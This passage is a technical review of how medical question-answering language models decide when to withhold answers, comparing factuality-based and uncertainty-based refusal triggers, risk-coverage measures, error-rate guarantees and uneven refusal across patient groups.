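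Subtracting A from the formula gives the improvement in accuracy, f(A − a)/(1 − f), which depends on the gap between the accuracy of all the answers and that of the withheld ones. If the withheld answers are more accurate than average, refusing lowers the accuracy of the released answers.

This has happened with both kinds of trigger. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested a factuality score on PubMedQA. A language model broke each question into conditions, and a smaller model judged how strongly the sentences of the research abstract supported or contradicted each one. The score was the largest gap between support and contradiction among the most important conditions. Withholding the lowest-scoring 10% or 20% of answers raised the error rate among the remaining answers for all six language models tested. For GPT-4o-mini, withholding 20% raised it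 from 51.5% to 56.0%. By the formula, about 67% of the withheld answers must have been right, compared with 48.5% of all answers. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that abstention substantially reduces errors at moderate coverage, but on PubMedQA that can only be true of refusal rates above 20%.

In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) found a similar failure with an uncertainty score. They gave six open models 920 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether vaping is harmful, along with web pages that supported or contradicted the right answer. When the models saw only the misleading page, they were right 42.5% of the time on average. Withholding the least confident 25%, 50% and 75% of their answers lowered accuracy by 1.2, 0.9 and 2.1 points. The probability of the chosen answer had an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.81 when the models saw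 only the correct page.

Han and colleagues improved the results by training a detector to recognise confident errors. When the model answered only a quarter of the questions, accuracy was 33 points higher with the detector than with the model's confidence alone. But they trained it only on cases where the retrieved page was misleading. A detector trained on other conditions had an AUROC of 0.46 on these cases, and a hospital doesn't know in advance which of its retrieved pages are wrong.

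### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the cut-off moves through the whole list of ranked answers. Suppose a score ranks five answers from most to least trustworthy, and in that order they are right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

| Coverage | Risk with this score | Risk with a perfect score | Average risk with random order |
|---|---|---|---|
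| 20% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 60% | 33% | 0% | 40% |
| 80% | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 19.7% | 13% | 40% |

The average in the last row approximates the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. The area depends on the model as well as the score, because a model that makes few errors has a low curve even if the system refuses at random. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, therefore use a normalised version:

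normalised AURC = (AURC − AURC of a perfect score) / (AURC of random order − AURC of a perfect score).

In the example this is (19.7 − 13)/(40 − 13), or 0.25. A perfect score gets 0 and a random one gets 1.

The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) uses the same three curves but counts in the other direction, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is random:

PRR = (area for random order − area for this score) / (area for random order − area for a perfect score).

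Over the whole range, the ratio is 0.75 here, which equals one minus the normalised AURC. Its advantage is that researchers can stop at a realistic refusal rate. If the five-answer system never refuses more than 40% of questions, only the rows with coverage of 60% or more matter. The average error rates in those rows are 32.8% for this score, 40% for random order and 21.7% for a perfect score, so the ratio falls to 0.39. The score looks good over the whole range mainly because its two top answers are right, which is little help to a hospital that wants most questions answered.

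Limiting the range of refusal rates can change which score performs better. Ye and colleagues tested scores on function calls, the instructions a language model uses to operate other software. Across all four sets of requests that the model could carry out, the probability of the whole output had a slightly higher AUROC than a version of semantic entropy, 0.76 against 0.74. When refusal rates were limited to 30%, semantic entropy had the higher PRR, 0.43 against 0.40. AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of right and wrong answers, including pairs whose scores are both far from any cut-off a hospital would choose.

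A model trained to decline on its own has only one point on the plot, so there is no area under a curve to measure. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare such models with other systems at the same coverage.

These measures also depend on the type of question. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 general-knowledge questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. They tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models. The average PRR for semantic entropy fell from 0.589 on the single-answer questions to 0.425 on all three versions mixed together. PRR fell for all the other scores too, including stated confidence, where it dropped from 0.611 to 0.319. Medical exam questions resemble the single-answer version, while patients often leave out their age, their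 other medicines or how long they have had a symptom. A curve drawn from MedQA may therefore make refusal look more effective than it would be with patients' questions.

### What a percentile leaves open

Setting the threshold at a percentile fixes how often the system refuses, but not how often its released answers are wrong. In the first table, the same 20% rule leaves an error rate of 12.5% with one model and 2.5% with the other. A hospital that needs to know the error rate has to measure it on answers that someone has marked as right or wrong.

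The rule also needs a reference set of past answers, because a system that answers one question at a time can't rank an answer against those it hasn't given yet. The developer sorts the past answers by score and uses the score at the twentieth percentile as the threshold from then on. If the questions change, the company behind the model updates it, or a new edition of UMLS adds links and raises FAITH's scores, the system may refuse 5% or 40% of questions instead of 20%. Sorting each day's answers separately would keep the rate at 20%, but the system would then withhold a fifth of its answers even on a day when all of them were right.

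Some scores have too many ties to set a threshold at every percentile. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers to each MedQA question from the open model Qwen3-8B. All eight agreed on 59% of the questions, so those questions have the same agreement score. A rule that withholds half of the answers by agreement would have to choose among the tied ones at random or use another score to separate them.

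### Cut-offs based on cost

A developer can instead start from how much harm a wrong answer does. Chow's rule compares the chance of an error with the penalty for refusing. An equivalent version gives a right answer a value of G, a wrong answer a cost of L, and a refusal a value of 0. If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering has an average value of pG − (1 − p)L, which is above zero when

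p > τ, where τ = L / (L + G).

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when the chance of being right is above 90%. Refusing may also do harm, for example if someone with stroke symptoms gets no answer and waits. If L is the harm of a wrong answer, G the benefit of a right one and r the harm of refusing, the cut-off is (L − r)/(L + G). With L = 9, G = 1 and r = 2, it falls to 70%. A system that weighs these harms can also use a higher cut-off for a question about the dose of a heart drug than for one about a blocked nose, whereas a single percentile applies to every question.

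This rule can show whether a percentile is too strict. Of the 200 answers withheld from the 95% model, 170 were right and 30 were wrong, so withholding all of them is worthwhile if an error is at least 170/30, or about 5.7, times as bad as a correct answer is good. That figure is an average, and the withheld answers closest to the cut-off are probably more accurate than the rest. If 47 of the 50 closest to the cut-off were right, withholding those 50 would be worthwhile only if an error were at least 47/3, or about 15.7, times as bad. The hospital might then do better to release them and refuse only 15% of questions.

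This approach works only if p is a real probability, which FAITH's scores and semantic entropy are not. A developer has to convert such scores to probabilities by fitting a curve to answers already marked right or wrong, and the curve may not be accurate for other questions.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) measured how badly a threshold can fail on questions from a different source than those used to calibrate it. They asked the open model Qwen3-14B whether each of its own answers was true, and used 500 TriviaQA trivia questions to convert the result into a probability. With τ at 65%, no more than about 35% of released answers should be wrong. On new TriviaQA questions, the system answered 40.2%, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. With the same filter, it answered 21.2% of the questions in NQ-Open, a collection of questions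 that people had typed into Google, and 63.2% of those answers were wrong.

A human review of 150 responses found 40 correct ones that the automatic grader had marked wrong, so the true error rates are probably lower than reported. But even after corrections from this review, the filter did worse on NQ-Open than a system that refused every question, averaged over cut-offs of 65% and 85%.

Terven and colleagues trained a copy of the model on 8,000 marked answers to predict which were right. This raised AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.65 to 0.79, but 45.7% of the answers released at the 65% cut-off were still wrong. Medical exam questions and patients' messages probably differ at least as much as these two collections do, so a probability fitted to MedQA is a poor basis for refusing patients' questions.

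### Limits on the error rate

A hospital might prefer to set the limit directly, for example by requiring that at most 10% of released answers are wrong. It could mark a sample of answers and choose the loosest cut-off that meets this limit on the sample, but some cut-offs will meet it by luck. If 8 of 100 released answers in the sample are wrong, the true error rate could easily be 12%. A high AUROC does not prevent this. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ability to rank errors does not guarantee any particular error rate among the selected answers.

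Statisticians handle this with an upper confidence bound such as Clopper–Pearson, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with the sample. For 8 errors in 100 answers, the 95% bound is about 14%, so this sample isn't enough to show that the error rate is within a 10% limit. With no errors, it takes 59 answers to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, turn this into a procedure for choosing a threshold. The developer lists K possible cut-offs before looking at any results. For each one, a program counts the answers it would release from a marked sample and the errors among them, and calculates an upper bound B. The system then uses the loosest cut-off t whose bound is within the limit α:

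t̂ = max { t : B(t; δ/K) ≤ α }.

δ is the accepted chance that the whole procedure fails, such as 5%. It is divided by K to make each test stricter, because trying more cut-offs makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If none passes, the procedure reports that the limit is unattainable. Otherwise, the true error rate of released answers is within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. The procedure works with any kind of score, so it would work for FAITH as well as for semantic entropy.

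In tests on general questions with seven older open models, the average error rates were nearly always within the limit. Qwen2.5-14B got 16.8% of a set of common-sense questions wrong. With a 10% limit, the system released 86.5% of the model's answers, of which 9.2% were wrong. With a 5% limit, it released 66.1%, of which 4.4% were wrong. Vicuna-7B got 41% wrong, and no cut-off could meet a 5% limit in any of 100 random splits of the data.

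Dong and Shinnou's proof doesn't cover the algorithm they print, which uses δ where the theorem has δ/K and tries every score in the sample as a cut-off. The theorem also requires that new questions come from the same population as the marked sample and that the marks be right, and both conditions are hard to meet in medicine. The first was not met when Terven and colleagues moved from trivia to Google searches. As for the second, a program marked TriviaQA answers as correct if their wording was similar enough to the reference. A grader like that might accept a sentence that differs from the reference only in naming the wrong gene, and the guarantee would then cover only the errors that the grader can detect.

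A guarantee can also apply to a less useful quantity. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) limits the wrong answers the system releases as a share of all questions, including those it refuses. A system that answers 20% of questions and gets a quarter of those wrong releases wrong answers to 5% of all questions, so it would meet a 5% limit, as would a system that never answers.

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang and colleagues apply a test like Dong and Shinnou's to medical questions. Their system, ProbeGuard, has Qwen3-8B write eight answers to each question. If the answers disagree, the system retrieves medical texts and tries again, for up to eight rounds. ProbeGuard sets one threshold for questions whose answers agree immediately and another for those whose answers agree only after retrieval. It refuses questions whose answers never agree. Among MedQA questions with immediate agreement, 100 of 746 answers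 (13.4%) were wrong. ProbeGuard ranks these 746 answers by whether the reasons behind the eight answers support each other and whether the model keeps its answer after reading evidence against it.

With a limit of 15%, ProbeGuard answered 55.3% of the questions that had immediate agreement, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. Out of every 100 such questions, it withheld about 36 right answers to avoid about 8 errors. The error rate without any refusals was 13.4%, which is within the limit, but ProbeGuard refused so many questions because the sample was too small to establish that. If half of the 746 questions were used to set the threshold, they would include about 50 errors, and the upper bound on the error rate would be nearly 17%. With more marked questions, ProbeGuard answered about nine in ten. Many of the refusals were therefore due to a shortage of marked data, which a hospital can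 fix by paying clinicians to mark more answers.

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the score, because a poor score only makes the system refuse more. This is useful to a hospital that doubts FAITH's formula or a model's confidence.

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, try to lose fewer answers by controlling the error rate only on average. With a limit of 15%, each released right answer adds 0.15 to a running total, each released wrong answer subtracts 0.85, and a refusal adds nothing. The total is zero when 15% of released answers are wrong. The procedure goes down the sorted list and stops while the total still leaves a small safety margin. The guarantee holds only as the marked sample becomes very large, so the error rate at any particular threshold may exceed the limit.

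They report that on MedMCQA, with two open models, this method released 58.7% of answers, about seven points more than the Clopper–Pearson bound allowed, at an average error rate of 13.8%. These results are hard to trust. The printed procedure applies its safety margin from the first answer on the list. Meeting that margin takes almost six right answers, so at a 15% limit the procedure would normally stop at the first answer and refuse everything. Some of the figures are also impossible. For Llama 3.1, one cut-off released 47.8% of answers with 11.9% wrong, and a looser cut-off on the same scores released 50.0% with 19.1% wrong. The number of added errors would have to exceed the number of added answers.

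### Uneven refusal across specialties and patients

A single threshold can make a model refuse questions from some groups far more often than from others, and the overall figures won't show this. Suppose the 1,000 questions in the first example, with 80% accuracy, consist of 900 from a large group of patients and 100 from a small one.

| | Large group | Small group | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
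| Accuracy with no refusals | 82% | 62% | 80% |
| Answers withheld | 160 (18%) | 40 (40%) | 200 (20%) |
| Right answers among those withheld | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Accuracy of released answers | 90% | 53% | 87.5% |

Overall accuracy rises to 87.5%, as before. The small group's refusal rate is more than twice as high, and the answers it receives are less accurate than they would have been without refusals. This can happen if the model assigns lower confidence to its correct answers for the small group than to its wrong ones, for instance because its training data showed how a disease looks mainly in other patients.

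*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that refusal can widen accuracy gaps between groups while improving average accuracy. Refusal still worked well for models that were equally accurate for every group before any refusals. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that uncertainty is often concentrated in groups with little training data, so more of their questions go unanswered.

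A factuality trigger can withhold more answers on some subjects than on others, even when the model is equally accurate on all of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that FAITH's scores for common diseases are normally distributed with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.15. A threshold that withholds 20% of those answers falls at about 0.27. If UMLS has less information on rare diseases, so that their scores average 0.30 with the same spread, the same threshold withholds about 43% of answers on them. Any gap in the UMLS graph that lowers scores for one subject has this effect.

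Direct measurements of refusal by group are easier to find in education than in medicine. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict how pupils will do on maths questions, with the overall refusal rate set at 20%. Refusal rates were between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender, but ranged from 15% to 18% for the younger year groups and from 22% to 29% for the older ones, most likely because older pupils get harder questions. Medical models may likewise refuse older patients' questions more often, because these patients more often have several diseases and take several drugs. In medicine, Testoni and Calixto found large differences in AUROC between specialties, which suggests that the same cut-off improves accuracy more in some specialties than in others.

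A separate threshold for each group can equalise the refusal rate or the error rate, but usually not both. If the model withholds 20% of answers in every specialty, the difficult specialties still have more errors. Holding errors to 10% everywhere means refusing more questions in those specialties. Equalising the error rate seems better for a safety measure, because a patient who receives an answer can't tell which specialties have high error rates, but it leaves some patients with much less help.

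Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured the effect of this choice on general exam questions, grouped by subject and difficulty. A single threshold, set with a confidence bound, exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed. They then gave each group its own threshold. If an answer fails that threshold, or the group has too little data to set one, their system tries the threshold of a broader group. On school science questions, this kept the two stronger models within the limit in all 500 trials, but the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder exam, one of those models refused every question and the other still slightly exceeded the limit in its worst group.

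When Salem and colleagues stopped grouping questions by difficulty, the limit failed in about 11% of trials, no better than with a single threshold under the same conditions. A hospital that grouped questions only by specialty might therefore miss difficulty, the division that matters most.

It is hardest to prove that the error rate is below the limit in groups with few marked answers. With five groups and an overall failure chance of 5%, each group's bound has to hold with 99% confidence. A specialty with 30 marked answers, all correct, would then have an upper bound of about 14% on its error rate, so it couldn't meet a 10% limit. It would need at least 44 marked answers, all correct. Until clinicians mark more answers in such a specialty, a system that requires proof for every group has to refuse every question in that specialty, however accurate the model is.

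## The direct comparison of the two triggers on MedQA

Zhou and colleagues tested a factuality trigger and an uncertainty trigger on the same answers. GPT-4o answered MedQA questions and wrote a justification for each choice. The researchers ranked the answers once by FAITH score and once by the model's uncertainty, then intervened on the worst-ranked share of each list, from 5% to 50%.

The comparison covered two interventions. Under Reject-to-Answer, the system withheld the selected answers. Under retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), it looked up relevant facts in the medical knowledge graph and had the model answer again with those facts in its prompt. The plots show the accuracy of the answers and the average FAITH score of the justifications. For Reject-to-Answer, accuracy must mean accuracy among the released answers, because refusing can't increase the number of correct ones.

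Both triggers improved both measures, but FAITH improved them more. Retrieval also improved both, particularly the FAITH score of the justifications. Zhou and colleagues report that FAITH kept its advantage with other language models. They call the improvements from refusal significant, but the main text shows them only as curves, with no accuracy figures, statistical tests or confidence intervals. It also refers readers to an appendix for the uncertainty score instead of naming it.

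### Why the average FAITH score had to rise

Withholding the answers with the lowest FAITH scores always raises the average FAITH score of the rest, just as removing the shortest pupils from a class raises its average height. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the system withholds the lowest fraction f, the new average is

μ + σ·φ(z) / (1 − f),

where z is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction f below it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there. With an invented mean of 0.40 and standard deviation of 0.15, withholding 20% raises the average to 0.45, and withholding 50% raises it to 0.52. The same would happen if FAITH's scores were random numbers.

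No other way of choosing the same number of answers could raise the average more. FAITH was therefore bound to do at least as well as the uncertainty score on this measure, so its lead there is not evidence that it is the better trigger.

The uncertainty trigger also raised the average FAITH score. This result is more informative than the factuality trigger's because it means that the answers GPT-4o was unsure of tended to have low FAITH scores.

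Accuracy is a fair test of both triggers because FAITH does not use the answer key. Refusals based on a score unrelated to the truth would leave accuracy roughly unchanged, so the rise in accuracy suggests that wrong answers get low FAITH scores more often than right ones do.

### Answering again with facts from the graph

The retrieval experiment has a similar problem. The system retrieves facts from the same graph that FAITH uses to score the new justification. If GPT-4o copies a retrieved fact into its justification, FAITH will probably find a direct link for that claim and give it a high score, whether or not the fact helps to answer the question. This may be why retrieval improved the justifications' scores more noticeably than their accuracy.

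Scores would also be likely to improve somewhat without retrieval. An answer's score depends partly on the question and partly on chance, such as which background facts the model happened to mention. The lowest scores probably reflect bad luck as well as hard questions, so a second attempt should score higher on average. With the mean and standard deviation above, the lowest 20% of answers average 0.19. If the scores of two attempts at the same question have a correlation of 0.6, asking again would raise that average to about 0.27. Measuring the effect of retrieval therefore requires a control group in which the model answers again without new facts.

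Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, ran such a control for a system in which the model's own uncertainty triggers retrieval. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 writes out its reasoning about a multiple-choice question, then labels each option true, false or unknown. If it labels any option unknown, the system fetches definitions from SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary that is also part of UMLS, and the model labels all the options again.

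On 1,000 medical questions from MedReason, the share of options that GPT-5.5 labelled correctly rose from 92.0% to 96.2%. In the control, which used 100 questions and no definitions, the share rose only from 91.8% to 92.0%, a change of one option. Ranjan and colleagues conclude that the definitions caused most of the improvement.

The reported counts make this doubtful. GPT-5.5 labelled only 95 options unknown at first and got 64 of these right the second time, which accounts for 1.6 of the 4.2 points. The other 2.6 points came from options for which the system had fetched no definition. The printed instructions for the first round have the model judge each option alone, while those for the second specify that exactly one option is correct and have the model compare them. This hint could explain much of the gain. The control might have ruled that out, but if the model labelled options unknown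 at the same rate, the control's 100 questions would have included only about ten such options.

The rise in correctly answered questions, from 829 to 925, is even harder to explain. That is an increase of 96, but the 95 unknown options can belong to at most 95 questions. Either the second round covered more questions than the paper describes, or one of the figures is wrong.

On MedQA, the same system raised GPT-5.5's share of correct labels from 97.4% to 98.4%. These percentages look high partly because they count options rather than questions, so a program that called all four options false for every question would get 75%.

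A medical vocabulary can supply only some of the missing knowledge. Many of the remaining errors in Ranjan and colleagues' experiment were on questions that needed an image or a treatment guideline, which SNOMED CT doesn't include. The search could also return the wrong concept. For "left lateral", an X-ray position, it returned a dental term for a gap between the teeth on the left side. GPT-5.5 ignored the definition and judged the option correctly, but a weaker model might not have.

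Zhou and colleagues suggest that using FAITH to select questions for retrieval is more cost-effective than retrieving facts for all of them. But FAITH has to check every answer before it can select any. Suppose extracting the claims from an answer takes four calls to GPT-4o, and the system answers 20% of 1,000 questions again. It then makes 5,200 calls: 1,000 for the first answers, 4,000 for extraction and 200 for the new answers. It also has to search the graph. Retrieving facts for every question before answering takes only 1,000 calls. Selection by FAITH therefore saves money only if retrieval is expensive or a much cheaper model extracts the claims.

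Selective retrieval may still be worthwhile if retrieved facts sometimes mislead a model that would have answered correctly without them. In *LEAF*, Tran, Wang and colleagues also check the facts in an answer to a medical question before using the results to guide retrieval. Whether the check is worth doing depends on how many correct answers it protects, which could be measured by comparing selective retrieval with retrieval for every question.

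### How strong was the uncertainty score?

FAITH's lead in accuracy means little unless we know which uncertainty score it beat. Bentegeac and colleagues found that two such scores for GPT-4o, its stated confidence and the probability of the letter it chose, had very different AUROCs. The table below uses these AUROCs and GPT-4o's 89% accuracy to estimate what each score would achieve on 1,000 MedQA questions if the system withheld 200 answers. It assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The middle row shows a hypothetical factuality score with an AUROC of 0.80.

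| Trigger | AUROC | Errors withheld, out of 110 | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.70 | 46 | 92.0% |
| Invented factuality score | 0.80 | 63 | 94.1% |
| Probability of the letter | 0.87 | 76 | 95.8% |

The same factuality score does about two points better than one uncertainty score and nearly two points worse than the other. If Zhou and colleagues used something like stated confidence, their result is compatible with FAITH being a worse trigger than a number that GPT-4o produces with almost no extra computation.

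The letter's probability may have worked less well in their experiment, however, because GPT-4o also wrote justifications. If it wrote them before choosing a letter, repeated answers would have been a better option, though not necessarily a strong one. Testoni and Calixto found that semantic entropy for GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of the model, had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.81 in six common specialties.

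Other recent results vary just as widely. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.70 for semantic entropy on a set of medical questions, against 0.62 for the probability of the whole answer. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), GPT-4.1 gave probabilities for several possible answers instead of a single confidence figure. The AUROC was 0.82 on MedQA but 0.58 on MedXpertQA, a harder set on which the model got about 40% right. A researcher could therefore make "model uncertainty" look strong or weak by changing the score, prompt or set of questions.

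### Obscure subjects

FAITH might also predict errors without detecting any false claims. True claims about rare diseases may get low scores because UMLS has little information on those diseases. Language models are probably less accurate on these diseases too, since fewer people write about them. Withholding low-scoring answers would then raise accuracy only by removing questions on obscure subjects.

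A trigger that worked this way would still be useful, but it would hardly require FAITH. A program could count the links that each disease or drug in the question has in UMLS and refuse when the count is low, before the model answered and without extracting any claims. Scoring the paths would have added nothing if this count raised accuracy as much as FAITH did.

One way to separate the explanations is to give FAITH two justifications for each question, one for the right option and one for a wrong option. Both would cover nearly the same subject, so a consistently lower score for the wrong justification would show that errors lower the score. The clinicians' marks on individual claims suggest that they do to some extent, since the claim FAITH scored lowest was often the one the clinicians considered worst. But those marks came from a small set of answers to another exam.

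Zhou and colleagues found that nearly half of the GPT-4o claims that FAITH identified as most incorrect concerned the signs and symptoms of diseases. They take this as evidence that GPT-4o struggles to work out a disease from a patient's signs. It could equally mean that UMLS records symptoms less completely than, say, the uses of drugs. Because FAITH selected the claims, the analysis can't distinguish a weakness in the model from one in the graph.

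### Thresholds, chance and newer models

Zhou and colleagues set the thresholds from the scores of the same questions on which they measured accuracy. A percentile threshold uses no information about which answers are right, so it can't be tuned to make accuracy look better. The main difference from use in a hospital is that the refusal rate here can't drift from its target. Choosing the uncertainty score or FAITH's settings based on accuracy on these questions would be a more serious problem, so those choices require a separate set of questions.

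Percentiles can also disadvantage a score based on repeated answers, because many questions may get the same score, as they did in *Unanimously Wrong*. FAITH's scores can take almost any value between −1 and 1, so they would rarely tie. If the unnamed uncertainty score counted repeated answers, part of FAITH's advantage at the highest refusal rates may have come from ties in that score.

Chance could also explain a small difference between the triggers. Suppose GPT-4o gets 140 of the 1,273 questions in MedQA's English test set wrong, and each trigger withholds 255 answers. Suppose FAITH withholds 80 of the wrong answers and the uncertainty score withholds 70, with 50 withheld by both. Selective accuracy would then be 94.1% with FAITH and 93.1% with the uncertainty score.

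In this example, FAITH catches 30 errors that the uncertainty score misses, and the uncertainty score catches 20 that FAITH misses. If the triggers were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 20% of the time. With 50 such errors, the split would have to be 33 to 17 or wider to meet the usual 5% standard, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.6 points in selective accuracy. Repeating the experiment with other models adds some evidence, but less than new questions would, because the same subjects may be poorly covered in UMLS and hard for every model.

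A better answering model makes the comparison harder. GPT-4.1 got about 94% of MedQA questions right in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, and leading models now score about 95% or higher. At 95%, even perfect refusal can raise accuracy by only five points, and the test set contains about 64 errors instead of 140. If the triggers disagreed on the same proportion of errors as before, they would disagree on only about 23. The split would have to be at least 17 to 6 to show a difference, so the comparison could easily miss a real advantage for FAITH.

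Newer models may also make different mistakes. If they have learned most of the facts that GPT-4o got wrong, a larger share of their errors may come from misreading a patient's history or weighing true facts badly, which a graph is less likely to reveal. But some of their errors may be false claims that they repeat with confidence, which an outside source is better able to catch. The results for GPT-4o don't show which effect would be larger.

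### What a fair comparison would need

A fairer test would have every trigger score the same fixed set of answers from one current model, so that differences in the model or the prompt could not affect the comparison. Free-text replies to patients' questions would be better than exam choices, since hospitals would use the system for such replies. They would also reveal an advantage of FAITH that MedQA hides. When a model picks the right letter for a false reason, a refusal counts as a lost correct answer on MedQA, but a clinician might want that reply withheld.

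The researchers would need several uncertainty scores. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tests 27 in medical consultations: 10 based on token probabilities, 13 on the consistency of repeated answers and 4 on stated confidence. Testing all of them against FAITH and reporting only the best would bias the comparison towards uncertainty, because one of the 27 might do well by luck. The researchers could instead use a separate set of questions to choose one score of each type before the main test.

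For a model that reasons before answering, Testoni and Calixto got more reliable results from token probabilities when they left out the reasoning and used only the final answer. FAITH gives an answer no score when none of its claims match the graph. The test should include these answers, because they are the cases in which a graph is least useful.

The comparison should also include simple alternatives, such as the length of the reply and the number of UMLS links its medical terms have. If FAITH can't beat these, it has little value as a trigger, even if it beats the uncertainty scores.

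The researchers should set both triggers to refuse the same share of questions, using thresholds chosen on a separate sample. Because the actual share may drift on new questions, they should report it and compare the accuracy curves at equal coverage. Refusal rates around 5% to 20% deserve the most attention, since few hospitals would want a system that refuses half their questions.

The two methods should also have equal budgets. If FAITH uses four extra model calls per answer, the uncertainty score should get four extra samples, or as many as the same money would buy once the cost of searching the graph is included. A second comparison could give each method as much computation as it can use. The results might differ, because FAITH may gain little from more calls, while semantic entropy usually becomes more precise with more samples.

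Clinicians would then grade the answers without knowing how any trigger had scored them. This is expensive, but they wouldn't have to grade every answer. When two triggers withhold the same number of answers, the difference in their selective accuracy depends only on the answers that one releases and the other withholds. If each trigger withholds 20% of answers, and half of those are also withheld by the other, clinicians need to grade 20% of the answers. A small random sample of the rest would be enough to estimate the overall error rate.

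Even so, the test would have to be large. Suppose FAITH catches 60% of the errors that only one trigger catches. An 80% chance of detecting this advantage requires about 194 such errors. With GPT-4o's error rate of 11% and the same overlap between triggers as in the earlier example, that takes about 4,900 questions, nearly four times as many as in MedQA's test set. For a model that gets 6% wrong, it takes about 9,000. A test with harder questions could be smaller because the model would make more errors, but the trigger that works best on hard questions might not work best on ordinary ones.

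Confidence intervals for the difference between the triggers should come from resampling the questions. A program draws a random set of questions from the test, with repeats allowed, recalculates the difference, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Each draw has to keep all the scores for a question together, because the two triggers often catch the same errors.

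The retrieval experiment needs its own comparisons. When a trigger selects an answer, the model should answer that question again twice, once with retrieved facts and once without, using the same instructions. In a further group, the model should get retrieved facts for every question from the start. Clinicians should judge the justifications, since a score based on UMLS would favour any answer that repeats what UMLS contains.

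## Errors each trigger misses, and systems that use both

A fact-checker and an uncertainty score use different evidence about an answer, so each can catch errors that the other misses. The table gives an example of each combination, using the ALS question and a patient who reports only a fever.

| | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| High factuality | The model names SOD1 in all ten replies, and the graph links SOD1 to ALS. | The model answers flu, a cold or pneumonia in different replies, and the graph links fever to all three. |
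| Low factuality | The model names SMN1 in all ten replies, and the graph links SMN1 directly only to a different disease. | The model names SMN1, SOD1 and a virus in different replies, and the user sees a reply that names SMN1. |

An uncertainty trigger withholds the answers in the right-hand column, and a factuality trigger withholds those in the bottom row. The uncertainty trigger misses the wrong answer SMN1 because the model gives it every time, but the factuality trigger catches it. The doubtful diagnosis of the fever gets past the factuality trigger because every claim in it is true, so only the uncertainty trigger withholds it.

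Answers with high factuality and low uncertainty can still be wrong. Suppose a patient who once had a severe reaction to penicillin asks about a bacterial throat infection, and the model recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, in every reply. Amoxicillin does treat such infections and the replies agree, so neither trigger causes a refusal, even though the drug could kill this patient. A correct answer can also have low factuality and low uncertainty, for example if it states a fact about an old drug and the knowledge graph doesn't yet include that fact.

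### Confident errors

A language model learns to predict text, so it can repeat a false statement with high probability if the statement was common in its training data. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that false answers can come with low uncertainty when a model's knowledge is systematically wrong or out of date. For example, doctors once advised many healthy older people to take daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack, but US guidelines now advise people aged 60 or over against starting it. A model trained mainly on older pages may recommend aspirin every time, and an uncertainty trigger can then miss the error. A factuality trigger can miss it too if it checks the advice against an outdated knowledge graph that still lists aspirin as preventing heart attacks.

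Models can similarly favor common diseases over rare ones. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* points out that agreement among replies reflects how likely the model is to generate a given diagnosis, which may differ from how likely the patient is to have the disease. If the training data contained far more about flu than about pneumonia, the model might diagnose the fever as flu ten times out of ten.

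Averaging token probabilities can also hide uncertainty about long medical names. In one case, the model wrongly diagnosed anticholinergic toxicity (a kind of drug poisoning). It was very uncertain about the first token, "Ant", but gave the next four tokens very high probabilities. Averaging over all five would hide most of that uncertainty.

The best counts of confident errors come from *Unanimously Wrong*, where 13.4% of Qwen3-8B's unanimous MedQA answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues found higher rates on the medical part of MMLU-Pro, another multiple-choice set (17.7%), and on MedMCQA (22.3%). The model's answers were unanimous on 55% to 59% of questions, so confident errors occurred on about 8% of all MedQA questions, 10% of MMLU-Pro's medical questions and 12% of MedMCQA questions.

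No agreement threshold is stricter than unanimity, so a system that relied on agreement alone could not get the error rate of its released answers on MedMCQA below 22.3%. This limit depends on the model. For HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model of about the same size, only 6.2% of unanimous MedQA answers were wrong.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* found the same problem with semantic entropy in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On trivia questions, many of Qwen3-4B's answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy close to zero. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical research questions, Ministral-8B could not get its error rate down to 15% at any threshold on an entropy-based score without refusing nearly every question. The paper doesn't report how often confident errors occurred overall.

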